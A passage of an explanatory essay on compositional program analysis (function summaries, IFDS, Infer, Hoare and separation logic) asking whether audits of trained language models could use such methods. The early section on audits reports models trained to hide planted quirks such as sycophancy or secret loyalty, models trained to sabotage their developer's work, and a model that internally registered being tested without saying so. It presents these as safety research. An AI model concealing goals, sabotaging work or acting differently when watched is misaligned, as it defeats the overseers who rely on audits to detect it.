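# Modularity and compositional reasoning in program analysis, and whether trained neural networks allow the same

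## What do program analysis and an audit of a neural network each try to find out?

Program analysis means working out facts about a program's behaviour from its code, without running the program on every input. Compilers have used it since the early 1960s to produce faster machine code, and programmers also use it to find errors before releasing their software. Current tools check codebases of many millions of lines. The usual explanation is that programmers divide their code into functions, so a tool can study one function at a time and then combine the results. A system is modular if its parts affect each other only in limited, describable ways. A method is compositional if it computes its result for the whole from its results for the parts.

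A large language model is software in the sense that a computer executes it, but its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. A training procedure adjusted them until the model's outputs scored well, and the people who ran that procedure cannot look at the numbers and tell what the model will do in a new situation. An audit of learned goals tries to establish what outcomes a trained model's behaviour is directed at. Such audits are still partly manual, and they miss things. Whether they could use the compositional reasoning that made software checking practical depends on whether a trained network has parts in anything like the way a program does.

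### One function, one property

A pointer is a value that gives the place in memory where some piece of data sits. The null pointer points nowhere, and a program that tries to follow it will usually crash. Here is a small function, in a language resembling Java, that returns the name to display for a user:

```
String label(int id) {
    User u = find(id);        // look the user up
    if (id == 0) u = GUEST;   // GUEST is a fixed record, never null
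    return u.name;            // crashes if u is null
}
```

The analysis should check that no null pointer is ever used. For this function, that means the last line never runs while `u` is null. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025), a set of university lecture notes, presents an analysis that checks this with two labels. At each point in the code, each variable is labelled either "definitely not null" or "may be null". Each kind of statement has a rule for updating the labels: a fresh allocation yields "definitely not null", assigning null yields "may be null", and copying a variable copies its label. If a variable's labels differ where two branches meet, the analysis keeps "may be null".

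Suppose the tool has only the information that `find` sometimes returns null. After the first line, `u` may be null. In the branch where `id` is 0, `u` becomes definitely not null, and in the other branch nothing changes. After the branches meet, `u` may therefore still be null, so the tool prints a warning at `u.name`, having covered every possible `id` without running the code on any of them.

Whether the warning is right depends on `find`. If `find` returns null for any unknown number, `label(7)` may well crash and the tool has found a real bug. But if `find` returns null only for 0, the second line handles the only case that could crash, and the warning is a false alarm, a report of an error that no execution can produce. The tool's two labels are too coarse to record that `u` is null only when `id` is 0. A different tool might assume that lookups succeed and print nothing. This avoids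 the false alarm, but if `find` does fail on 7, it leaves a missed bug, an error that some execution produces and the tool does not report.

An analysis is sound if it never misses a violation of the property it checks, though it may raise false alarms. (Møller and Schwartzbach note that people use the word the other way round for automated testing tools, calling a tool sound if every error it reports is genuine.) Soundness is easy to achieve alone but hard to achieve with few warnings. A tool that warned at every use of every pointer would be sound but useless.

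Much depended on a single fact about `find`. A tool can store that fact in a summary, which describes what a function requires and does. At each call to the function, the tool uses the summary in place of the function's code.

Pointers also let one line change something it does not mention. In an example from Møller and Schwartzbach, `p` holds a non-null pointer, `q` holds the address of `p`, and a later line writes null through `q`, which makes `p` null without naming it. The null check detects this only because a separate points-to analysis has already listed the places `q` may point to, and the check can be no more precise than that list.

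### Why every tool approximates, and what it costs

An alternative is testing, which means running the program on some inputs and observing what happens. Testing can find errors but generally can't show that none remain. The same lecture notes include a short C program whose many pointer errors all stay hidden unless someone runs it with exactly 42 arguments.

A perfect analysis is also impossible. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, states that no procedure can decide, for all programs in a general-purpose language, whether a program has a given non-trivial property. A non-trivial property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't. The proof idea can be shown with a program that sets `x` to 17, runs another, arbitrary program, and sets `x` to 18 if that program ever stops. A tool that could always determine whether `x` stays at 17 could also determine whether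 any program stops, which Turing had already proved impossible. The problem remains even for programs that are sure to stop, since no analysis can decide in general whether they may fail.

So every tool approximates, and its designers choose which way it errs. Many analysers for real languages give up some soundness to run faster and report fewer false alarms.

Speed matters because programs can be very large. Whether an analysis scales depends on how its running time, its memory use and the human effort it requires grow with the size of the code. The standard points-to analysis, Andersen's algorithm, takes time proportional to the cube of the program's size in the worst case. At that growth rate, if it took one second to analyze ten thousand lines, it would take a billion seconds, or about 32 years, to analyze ten million. Steensgaard's algorithm does the same job in nearly linear time by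 treating every assignment as if it ran in both directions, but it produces longer, less precise lists of where each pointer may point. Human effort grows too, because somebody has to read the warnings and some tools also require programmers to annotate their code.

Analyzing a program part by part can change how the work grows with the size of the code. If each function takes about the same effort to study alone, and combining the results takes little effort, then ten times the code takes ten times the work. Whether these conditions hold depends on the code as much as on the tool.

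### A trained transformer as an object of analysis

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. The auditor has the model's weights, the numbers that training produced and that stay fixed while the model runs. For each input, the model uses the weights to compute more numbers, called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes activations as opaque to a human reader, and they do lack the variable names and comments that help people read source code.

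There is a layout, though, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of it that most later work uses. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, each made of an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, also called an MLP layer. (GPT-3, a large model of 2020, has 96 such blocks.) Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds its result back in. Writing x₀ for the initial vector, a₁, a₂ and so on for the outputs of the attention layers, and m₁, m₂ and so on for those of the MLP layers, the vector after the last block is

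x = x₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + …

where every term depends on the sum of the terms before it. This running sum is the residual stream. All layers read from it and write to it, and a final step converts it into a prediction of the next token.

An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head moves information between tokens by reading from the residual stream at one token and writing to it at another. An MLP layer works on one token at a time. It contains hidden units called neurons, which each output a single number, and it typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues made good progress on small models that had only attention heads and reported much less success with MLP layers.

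Heads, neurons and layers are parts of a network's design, fixed before training starts, and an engineer can point to each of them in the code that runs the model. But while `label` takes in one integer and returns one string, a layer takes in the accumulated output of everything before it. Because the stream is a plain sum, any layer can connect directly to any later one. Elhage and colleagues show how to compute the strength of such a connection by multiplying the earlier layer's output weights by the later layer's input weights. GPT-3 has 192 layers, counting attention and MLP layers separately, which makes more than 18,000 pairs. The closest equivalent in software is a program whose functions all communicate through one block of shared memory, as `p` and `q` do on a small scale.

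The residual stream is also a crowded memory. Halfway up a 50-block model, the neurons in the blocks below outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, so they cannot each have their own dimension. One way to fit more in is superposition, in which a model represents more features than there are dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. But a single head uses only a small slice of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of thousands, and two heads can easily write to separate slices and never interact. The architecture therefore permits separation without enforcing it, and how much separation a trained model has is an empirical question.

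### Decidable in principle

Rice's theorem depends on programs that can run forever and use unlimited memory, so it does not apply to a network with fixed weights, a maximum input length and fixed-precision numbers. Such a network has finitely many possible inputs, and one pass through it always ends, so any precisely stated question about its outputs could in principle be settled by trying every input. In practice, there are too many inputs to try. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ different inputs just ten tokens long.

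Methods smarter than brute force exist, but they have limits too. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied one of the simplest questions about a transformer that accepts or rejects texts, which is whether it accepts any text at all. Many safety checks reduce to this question. For instance, to verify that a model accepts only messages in which a key is followed by a proper value, one searches for an accepted message in which it isn't. With no limit on input length and no fixed limit on precision, the question is undecidable, even for fairly simple transformers. It becomes decidable if the input length is capped, or if arithmetic uses a fixed number of bits, as it does on real hardware. Even then, the problem is very hard. The length-limited version is complete for NP or for NEXPTIME, depending on how the cap is stated, and the fixed-precision version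 is NEXPTIME-hard if the design leaves the encoding of word positions open. No fast algorithm is known for NP-complete problems, and it is proven that none exists for NEXPTIME-hard ones. These results concern encoders, which read a text and return a verdict. A chat model, which feeds its own output back in as further input, is unlikely to be easier to check.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that alignment is not solvable in general, partly on the basis of a related proof by Agarwal. The proof shows that checking a non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks and undecidable for architectures that can carry out any computation. The conclusion is right for guarantees that cover every possible system, but it implies little about a particular model. Program analysis tools are useful despite a theorem from 1953 that is at least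 as discouraging, because they accept approximate answers and because the programs people write are far more orderly than the worst case. For example, a two-line program can read three integers and check whether their cubes add up to 42. Nobody knew whether the answer could be yes until 2019, when a search that took more than a million hours of computing found that it can. Few programs in commercial use resemble this one. The obstacle for networks is therefore the amount of work that checking them takes, which depends on how orderly trained networks are.

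### What an audit of learned goals asks

"No null pointer is used" has an exact meaning, and a single execution can violate it. Saying that a model has a goal is less exact. It is a claim about what the model's behaviour tends to bring about across many situations, including ones no auditor has tried, and there is no agreed formula for that. In practice, auditors look for something more concrete. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) define alignment auditing as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. To measure how well it works, they produced 56 models, each with one of 14 planted quirks, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and trained the models not to confess. They then had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigate. It could write up to 25,000 tokens per audit and make ten guesses at the end.

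With ordinary conversation as its only tool, the investigator named the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, in which a helper model wrote many varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The investigator was small and had a short budget, so these rates are weak evidence of what the best possible audit could achieve. The variation between target models is more informative. The same tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions of it, but its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from example conversations and had received the stronger training against confession. An auditor of a real model does not know which of these situations applies.

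Audits of this sort are a form of testing. They run the model on chosen inputs and can miss any behaviour those inputs don't trigger. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 transcripts from some 700 starting instructions, and a human researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. The researcher classified all five correctly. On its own, the automated auditor identified one of the three saboteurs. It had almost always flagged the incriminating transcripts from the other two, but lost that evidence when it condensed thousands of transcripts into one report and a set of average scores. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal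 themselves, which made this an easy case. Harder cases need more transcripts and more hours of work, and each new model needs its own audit.

Researchers have another reason to look beyond testing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's researchers expect to catch fewer problems by reading what models write, because newer models do more of their reasoning without putting it into words. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated activations into text and found cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't say so in its output. If a model behaves differently when it represents its situation as a test, no number of test transcripts will show how it behaves when it doesn't.

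The alternative is to examine the weights and activations themselves, as program analysis examines code. The most ambitious version of this was to take whole networks apart. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact, but over the past year it has moved towards work with a more immediate use in safety. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. These changes suggest that nobody has yet found an easy way to find these components, though they don't prove that the components aren't there.

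Analyzing software took less work when it was done one part at a time, using parts that programmers had already defined. Do trained neural networks have parts that can be analyzed this way?

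## How do function summaries avoid checking every path through a program?

Suppose a program calls 100 functions one after another, and each function contains ten independent two-way branches. Each function then has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths. Since any path through one function can be followed by any path through the next, the whole program has 1,024¹⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ paths, or about 10³⁰¹. If we count each function's paths separately and add them up, the total is only 100 × 1,024 = 102,400.

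The smaller count is enough only if later functions depend very little on which path an earlier function took. If they depend only on whether one pointer is null, each function passes one of two cases to the next, and a tool that analyzes every function once per case covers at most 204,800 paths. The saving would disappear if every path produced a different value and later branches depended on that value, because the second function would start from 1,024 cases and the third from about a million.

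The null check described earlier merges its labels wherever two branches meet, so it doesn't follow each path separately inside a function. Function calls are still a problem. The simplest precise way to handle them is inlining, which means analysing a fresh copy of the called function's code at every call. If each function in a chain calls the next one twice, the function 30 levels down needs 2³⁰ copies, more than a billion. Some tools inline anyway, including the analyser in *Scaling Symbolic Execution to Large Software Systems* (2024), which has hand-written models for widely used functions such as those in the C standard library.

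An analysis can instead save computation by keeping one copy of each function and treating calls and returns as ordinary jumps. A fact that enters a function from one caller can then return to a different caller. No real execution follows such a path, so the tool reports false alarms.

### Computing each function's effect once

*Two Approaches to Interprocedural Data Flow Analysis* (Sharir and Pnueli, 1978; better known as a 1981 book chapter) described two ways around both problems. In the functional approach, the tool first works out how the facts that hold at a function's start determine those that hold at its end. For a check on one pointer, the result is a table with two rows. The tool then treats each call as a single operation and looks up its effect. Once it has these effects for all functions, it goes through the program from the start, using the facts that actually hold there.

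A recursive function, which calls itself, makes this circular, because the tool needs the function's effect in order to compute it. Sharir and Pnueli break the circle by starting from a provisional effect and recomputing until nothing changes, a state known as a fixed point. Here is their example, slightly reformatted:

```
main:  read a, b
       t = a * b
       call p
       t = a * b      // can the compiler skip this?
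       print t

p:     if a == 0 return
       a = a - 1
       call p
       t = a * b
       return
```

A compiler can skip the second multiplication in `main` if `a * b` is "available", meaning that the program has already computed it and has changed neither `a` nor `b` since. In the first round, the effect of the inner call to `p` is still unknown, so the analysis counts only the path where `a` is 0. That path changes nothing, so the analysis provisionally concludes that `a * b` is available at the end of `p` if it was available at the start.

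In the second round, the tool uses this effect for the inner call. On the longer path, `a = a - 1` makes `a * b` unavailable, the inner call leaves it unavailable, and the last multiplication makes it available again. Whichever path runs, `a * b` is available at the end if it was available at the start. This is the same effect as before, so the tool stops. Since `main` computes `a * b` just before calling `p`, the later multiplication is redundant. A method that only listed the variables `p` may change would have missed this redundancy, because `p` does change `a`.

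Sharir and Pnueli prove that, under two conditions, the process ends and is as precise as following every path with properly matched calls and returns. The number of possible sets of facts must be finite, and merging facts before a step must give the same result as merging them after it, a property called distributivity.

Exact numbers can break the first condition. In another of their examples, a function sometimes adds 1 to a variable, calls itself and then subtracts 1. A tool that tabulates the function's effect value by value needs the result for 1 to find the result for 0, and the result for 2 to find the result for 1, so it never finishes. A tool that represents the effect as a formula finds after two rounds that the variable always ends up unchanged. But if the function replaces "add 1" with slightly more complicated arithmetic, even the tool that uses formulas can run forever.

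Sharir and Pnueli's other method, call strings, keeps a single graph of the whole program and tags every fact with the list of calls that have not yet returned. At a return, a fact may go back only to the last call in its tag. A tool can easily shorten the tags by keeping only the last few calls, with some loss of precision. If the tags are not shortened, recursion can make them grow without limit. They show that a finite length is enough when the set of possible facts is finite, but that length can be impractical. For available expressions, their general bound is nine times the number of call sites, although they go on to improve it.

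### Facts as nodes in a graph

Storing a function's effect can itself take a lot of memory. With 20 yes-or-no facts there are 2²⁰ possible sets of facts, so a full table of effects has more than a million rows. *Precise Interprocedural Dataflow Analysis via Graph Reachability* (Reps, Horwitz and Sagiv, 1995) gives a much smaller representation for a large class of problems, which the paper names IFDS (interprocedural, finite, distributive, subset).

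In an IFDS problem, distributivity means that a statement's effect on a set of facts is the union of its effects on each fact alone. A tool can therefore represent the effect as arrows between individual facts. If a statement creates a fact regardless of what held before, as when it assigns null to a pointer, the arrow starts from an extra node that represents "always true". With D facts there are at most (D + 1)² arrows, which is 441 for 20 facts. Copying a pointer is distributive because the copy may be null exactly when the original may be. Tracking constants through `z = x + y` isn't, since the value of `z` depends on `x` and `y` together.

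The algorithm makes a node for every pair of a program point and a fact, and joins the nodes with these arrows. A fact may hold at a point if a valid route leads from the start of the program to the node for that pair. A route is valid if each return on it matches the call that entered the function, as a closing bracket matches its opening one. Whenever the algorithm finds a valid route from a fact at a function's entry to a fact at its exit, it adds a shortcut, called a summary edge, across the calls to that function.

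The following program uses `find` and `GUEST` from the earlier example, where `find` may return null and `GUEST` is never null:

```
User keep(User u) {
    count = count + 1;
    return u;
}
User choose(User a, User b) {
    if (count > 100) return keep(a);
    return keep(b);
}
void show(int id) {
    User v = choose(GUEST, find(id));
    User w = choose(GUEST, GUEST);
    print(w.name);
    print(v.name);
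}
```

The search for null pointers goes like this:

1. In `show`, the second argument of the first call may be null, so the algorithm enters `choose` with the fact "`b` may be null".
2. In `choose`, only the second call to `keep` passes `b` on. The algorithm enters `keep` with "`u` may be null".
3. In `keep`, the counter has no effect on `u`, and the last line returns it. This gives a route from "`u` may be null" to "the result may be null", and the algorithm adds the shortcut at both calls to `keep`.
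4. Back in `choose`, the fact about `b` takes its shortcut and reaches the exit. The algorithm adds a shortcut from the second argument to the result at both calls to `choose`.
5. In `show`, the second argument of the first call may be null, so `v` may be null and the tool warns at `v.name`. Both arguments of the second call are `GUEST`. No null fact reaches the start of that shortcut, so there is no warning at `w.name`.

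Four chains of calls lead from `show` to `keep`, but the algorithm followed the null fact through `keep` only once. If it had treated returns as ordinary jumps, the null from the first call to `choose` could have returned to the second call, and the tool would have printed a false alarm at `w.name`.

In the worst case, the algorithm takes time proportional to E·D³, where E is the number of steps between statements in the program's control flow and D is the number of facts. For a fixed number of facts, the time grows in proportion to the size of the code. Ignoring the brackets would reduce the bound to E·D². Reps and colleagues compared the two versions on four C programs of 897 to 2,388 lines, looking for variables that a program may read before setting them. The programs had 70 to 142 facts each, so the two bounds differed by a factor of 70 or more, but matching brackets took only 1.3 to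 3.4 times as long. It cut warnings from 127 to 11 on a parser for C, but only from 775 to 767 on another program.

These programs are tiny by current standards, and the tests did not account for pointers that refer to the same data. The method is still in use, though. *PyFlow* (2026) analyses Python with IFDS, computing each pair of entry and exit facts once and reusing it at every call site.

### A null pointer in the DuckDuckGo app

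Infer, an analyser that Facebook developed, found a bug of this kind spanning three functions in the Android app of the search engine DuckDuckGo. Facebook's *Finding inter-procedural bugs at scale with Infer static analyzer* (2017) shows the code. A function named `selectFeedById` looks up an item in the app's database and returns null if the database returns no row. Another function, `feedItemSelected`, calls it with an identifier and passes the result to a second function, also named `feedItemSelected`, which reads the item's web address. If the item is null, the app crashes.

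Infer's summaries consist of pairs of conditions, a precondition and a postcondition. If the precondition holds before a call, the postcondition holds after it. In simplified form, the summary of `selectFeedById` has the precondition that the database reference is valid and the postcondition that the result is either null or a valid item. The summary of the function that reads the web address has five pairs, and all five preconditions require a valid item. When Infer analyses the function that calls both, it considers the null result and the valid result separately. The null result satisfies none of the five preconditions, so Infer reports an error without analysing either of the called functions again.

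Infer derived these conditions from the code without anyone having written them down, using a technique called bi-abduction to work out the preconditions. Tools that examine one function at a time could also have found the bug, but only if programmers had marked which values may be null. A DuckDuckGo developer fixed the bug after seeing the report.

A summary can reveal a possible crash without showing whether it ever happens. Infer also reported a null pointer in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, with a trace through eight functions in six files. The conditions for the null result were complicated, and after several hours Facebook's engineers still didn't know whether any execution could meet them.

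Blackshear, Distefano and Villard explain in *Building your own compositional static analyzer with Infer.AI* that Infer sorts functions by which calls which and analyses called functions before their callers, so that each summary is ready when it is needed. For groups of functions that call each other, it repeats the analysis until it reaches a fixed point. The number of function analyses then grows linearly with the number of functions, but each summary has to suit callers that Infer hasn't yet analysed.

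### The same idea applied to paths

DART, a testing tool from 2005, follows paths one by one. It runs a program on some input, records the condition at each branch, and asks a constraint solver for another input that would take a different branch. Repeating this can in principle cover every path, but that could again mean checking 10³⁰¹ paths. *Compositional Dynamic Test Generation* (Godefroid, 2007) introduced a version called SMART, which tests functions separately and stores the results as summaries. A function's summary lists, for each path explored, the condition on the inputs and the resulting condition on the outputs.

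If a program has n functions with at most b paths each, SMART needs at most n·b runs, while DART may need exponentially many. For the program with 100 functions, n·b is 102,400. Godefroid's example has two functions. One finds the first occurrence of a character in a string of at most k characters and has 2k paths. The other calls it and checks the following character, and has three paths of its own. DART needs 3k − 1 runs and SMART needs 2k + 3, or 299 and 203 when k = 100. The gain is modest because there are only two functions. In a test on part of oSIP, a C library of about 30,000 lines for internet telephony, the number of runs grew linearly with the length of the incoming message for SMART and much faster for DART.

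Summaries shift some of the work to the solver. A summary can list up to b alternatives, and reasoning about the whole list takes time exponential in b in the worst case. Summaries still save work because the solver has to find only one alternative that leads to the desired branch, whereas DART would run them all.

Godefroid proves that SMART covers the same paths as DART if the solver can handle every condition in the program. Code that compares a hash of its input with 100 breaks this assumption, since hash functions are designed to make it hard to find an input from its hash. Two inputs may then fit the same entry in a summary and still take different paths.

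These summaries also cover only some of what a function really does, whereas those of a sound analysis cover everything it could do and perhaps more. *Scaling Symbolic Execution to Large Software Systems* calls the first kind must summaries and the second kind may summaries. Must summaries can show that an error occurs, and may summaries can show that it is impossible. *Compositional May-Must Program Analysis* reports that a tool using both kinds did significantly better on 69 Windows Vista device drivers than versions using only one.

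### Re-analysis after an edit

If a tool keeps its summaries, it doesn't have to reanalyse the whole program when a programmer changes a function. It reanalyses that function and compares the new summary with the old one. If they match, no caller can be affected, so the tool stops. Otherwise it reanalyses the callers, then their callers if the callers' summaries have changed too. *VeriFly* (2021) does this while a programmer is typing. It stores the analysis results, records which depend on which, and recomputes only those that an edit affects.

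Facebook timed Infer on OpenSSL, which had over 300,000 lines in 700 files. The full analysis took 22 minutes and 20 seconds on one processor, after five minutes of translating the code into Infer's internal form. After an edit that added a null check to one file, Infer processed only that file, and translation and analysis together took 41 seconds. An edit that changes the summary of a function with thousands of callers could take far longer to analyze. Changes outside functions are also hard to handle. In its review of related work, *Interactive Abstract Interpretation* (2022) notes that it is unclear how to avoid a complete re-analysis when, for instance, the initial value of a global variable changes.

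Test summaries can also stay valid after a program is edited. *Statically Validating Must Summaries for Incremental Compositional Dynamic Test Generation* (Godefroid, Lahiri and Rubio-González, 2011) uses a static analysis to identify the ones that do, so that only the others require new test runs.

### When summaries grow too large

A summary that has to suit every possible caller may need to distinguish many cases. Zhang, Mangal and colleagues (2014), in *Hybrid Top-down and Bottom-up Interprocedural Analysis*, give the example of a function that opens a file and then closes it. Their analysis checks that programs never open a file twice or close one that isn't open, and tracks which variables refer to which file. The function has two statements and no branches, but its summary has four cases. Either the function's argument definitely refers to the file in question, or it definitely doesn't,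 or neither is certain, and the uncertain case splits in two depending on whether a separate pointer analysis can rule the reference out. In real programs, the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of statements.

In tests on 12 Java programs of roughly 60,000 to 250,000 lines, the bottom-up analysis, which computes summaries for all possible callers, finished on only the two smallest. On the others it ran out of memory or took more than 24 hours. The top-down analysis, which starts from the main function and considers only situations that arise, finished on nine. But its summaries were so specific that it could seldom reuse them, and on a document-indexing program it computed 2.26 million of them in 43 minutes.

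Their own tool, SWIFT, begins top-down. When a function has come up in more than five different situations, SWIFT computes a general summary for the most common case only, and it analyses the function again if a rarer case appears. It gives the same results as the top-down analysis. It finished on all 12 programs, and on the indexing program it took under two minutes and computed about 20,000 top-down summaries. It was slower than the top-down analysis on the two smallest programs. The bottom-up failures show that dividing a program into functions doesn't guarantee a fast analysis, but they don't mean that bottom-up summaries fail in general, because tracking which variables refer to the same object is unusually demanding.

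Sometimes a summary grows large because of what it is designed to record. Blackshear and colleagues describe an early design for detecting unsafe access to shared memory, in which each summary stored the complete chain of calls leading to every access. In an example with only seven functions, the top function's summary had more than 50 entries. They fixed this by storing only the last call for each access.

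Other designs postpone part of the summary. Many programs contain calls whose target depends on the type of an argument, so a summary made before the caller is known must cover every possible target. The analysis can either track the targets separately, which multiplies the cases, or merge them, which loses precision. *Hybrid Inlining* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) leaves such statements unresolved in the summary and passes them up through the callers until one caller determines the type. Compared with an analysis that ignored callers, this added 65% to the running time on a standard set of Java programs and 1% on a set of industrial ones. Most statements had the same effect regardless of the caller.

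Christakis and Godefroid's *IC-Cut* (2016) decides function by function whether a summary is worthwhile. It measures the complexity of each function's interface while the program runs, and summarises only functions whose interfaces are simple enough. It tests the rest together with the code that calls them.

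## How do types, contracts and separation logic let one function be checked alone?

IC-Cut summarises only functions with simple interfaces, so how much work it saves depends on how programmers divided the code. An interface is everything the rest of a system needs to know about a part to use it. For a function, that means what callers must supply and what they can rely on afterwards. If the interface is complete, a tool can check the function without analysing its callers, and each caller without analysing the function's code.

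### Hiding design decisions

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compared two ways of dividing up a small indexing program. The program repeatedly moves the first word of each line of text to the end, then prints all the resulting versions in alphabetical order. The line "red fox runs" also appears as "fox runs red" and "runs red fox", so a reader can look it up under any of its words.

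One design follows the steps of the processing. It has a module that reads the lines, one that forms the shifted versions, one that sorts them, one that prints them, and one that calls the other four in turn. They share tables in memory, so they all depend on the exact layout of those tables. In the other design, each module hides a decision. Only the line-storage module contains code that depends on how the program stores lines. Other modules call its functions, such as `CHAR(r,w,c)`, which returns character `c` of word `w` in line `r`. Parnas listed five decisions that programmers might later want to change:

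| Decision | Modules to edit if each module is a step | Modules to edit if each module hides a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in main memory | All | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into a machine word | All | Line storage |
| Indexing the shifted lines instead of storing them in full | Shifter, sorter, output | Shifter |
| Sorting everything before printing starts | Sorter, output | Sorter |

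Parnas called the principle information hiding. It also affects how much someone has to read. In the step-by-step design, parts of the tables that the output module uses make sense only to a reader who knows how the other modules work. Parnas judged that people could understand that design only as a whole, but admitted this was subjective. One small program and five hand-picked changes are weak evidence, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the program's size, because changing a decision can't break a module whose code doesn't depend on it.

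An interface can also reveal too much. Parnas's design specified the order in which the shifter lists its lines. He later considered this an error because it ruled out a version that produces the lines in alphabetical order and needs no sorting.

Parnas also noted that the two designs could produce identical machine code. The boundaries between modules are in the source code, which people read and edit, and they may disappear when a compiler translates it. Anyone looking for boundaries in a trained network has only the equivalent of the machine code to examine.

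### Type signatures and linking

A programmer can ignore an interface that exists only in the documentation, but a type system makes the compiler enforce part of it. A function's type signature, such as `User find(int id)`, gives the types of its parameters and result. When the compiler processes `label`, the function from the first example, it needs only the signature of `find`, not its body, to check that `label` passes an integer and treats the result as a `User`. When it processes `find`, it checks that the code returns a `User` without examining the callers.

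Logicians write this kind of check as E ⊢ a : A, meaning that the fragment a has type A if the assumptions E hold. For `label`, E includes the assumption that `find` takes an integer and returns a `User`. A program called a linker later joins the separately compiled fragments. For a simple typed language, one can prove that the linked program contains no type errors if three conditions hold:

- Each fragment passes its own check under its own assumptions.
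- Each assumption matches the type of the fragment that supplies the missing name.
- No two fragments define the same name.

The proof treats linking as substitution. The linker replaces an assumed name with the actual code, which has the assumed type, so the fragment around it still passes its check. Matching the assumptions requires only the signatures. A library's developers can therefore rewrite `find` and link the new version to the old compiled `label`, as long as its signature stays the same.

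Real languages don't always meet these conditions. A C++ template is code written for types that a caller chooses later, and the compiler can't fully check it until then. In the 1990s, classes in the language Eiffel could each pass their own check and still cause a type error when combined.

Type checking takes little computation partly because types leave out much of what a function does. In Java, null is a permitted value of type `User`, so the signature of `find` doesn't show whether `label` can crash. Kotlin has one type for users that may be null and another for users that can't be, but its types can't express that `find` returns null only when `id` is 0.

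### Preconditions and postconditions

A contract is usually written as a Hoare triple {P} C {Q}, named after the computer scientist Tony Hoare. P is a precondition and Q a postcondition, as in Infer's summaries. The triple means that if P holds before the code C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) reports that Turing suggested in 1949 that programmers write assertions "which can be checked individually". Hoare's 1969 paper gave rules for doing this with ordinary program text.

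If `find` returns null only for 0, its contract is

{true} u = find(id) {id = 0 or u ≠ null}

This is enough to remove the false alarm in `label`, because it guarantees that `u` is not null whenever the next line does not change `u`.

Triples can be combined, so {P} C₁ {R} and {R} C₂ {Q} together imply {P} C₁; C₂ {Q}. In 1971, Hoare added a rule for function calls. Once {P} body {Q} is proved for a function's body, every caller can use the result with its own arguments in place of the parameters. The caller must ensure that P holds before the call and can rely on Q afterwards.

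If the function is recursive, the proof may assume that the inner calls satisfy the contract. This is sound because the triple covers only runs that finish, and in those the calls nest to a finite depth. The innermost call makes no further recursive calls, so the proof covers it without the assumption, then covers the call around it, and so on outwards. Proving that the function finishes takes a separate argument, typically that some quantity shrinks with every call and can't shrink forever.

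Hoare's rule restricts which arguments a caller may pass. Suppose a function with parameters `x` and `v` sets `x` to `v + 1`, so its postcondition is `x = v + 1`. If a caller passes the same variable `a` for both parameters, the postcondition becomes `a = a + 1`, which is never true. The rule excludes such calls by requiring that the variables a function may change are all different and appear in none of its other arguments.

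The problem here is aliasing, where two names refer to one memory cell. Apt and de Bakker proposed rules that allowed aliasing, but Cartwright and Oppen (1981) objected that these rules required a separate proof of the function's body for every pattern of aliases. Three parameters that may alias one another have five such patterns, and ten have 115,975.

### The frame rule

Pointers make aliases harder to spot, as in the earlier example where a write through `q` changed `p`. The command `[x] = 4` writes 4 to the memory cell at address `x`. One can't infer that `[y]`, the content of the cell at address `y`, stays the same, because `x` and `y` may hold the same address.

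Large proofs depend on the inference that fails here, which Reynolds (2002), in *Separation Logic*, calls the rule of constancy: from {P} C {Q}, infer {P and R} C {Q and R}, provided that C changes no variable in R. Without such a rule, a function's contract would have to list everything the function leaves unchanged, and that list would depend on the rest of the program.

One remedy is to state which structures don't overlap. Reynolds shows how awkward this becomes with a short program that reverses a linked list, which is a chain of records that each hold the address of the next. The program keeps two lists, one already reversed and one still to be reversed, and it malfunctions if they share a record. The proof therefore needs a clause stating that no record is reachable from both. If the program should also leave a third list alone, the proof needs another clause to keep that list apart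 from the other two. With ten lists, there are 45 pairs to keep apart.

Separation logic, which Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, has a form of "and" that rules out overlap in memory. The formula P * R, read "P and separately R", is true if one can split the memory into two parts that don't overlap, with P true of one part and R true of the other. Joining the formulas for ten lists with nine stars therefore states that no two of the lists overlap. The formula x ↦ 3 describes a piece of memory with a single cell, at address x, containing 3. So x ↦ 3 * y ↦ 3 implies that x and y are different addresses, and x ↦ 3 * x ↦ 3 is never true.

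The frame rule replaces the rule of constancy:

from {P} C {Q}, infer {P * R} C {Q * R}

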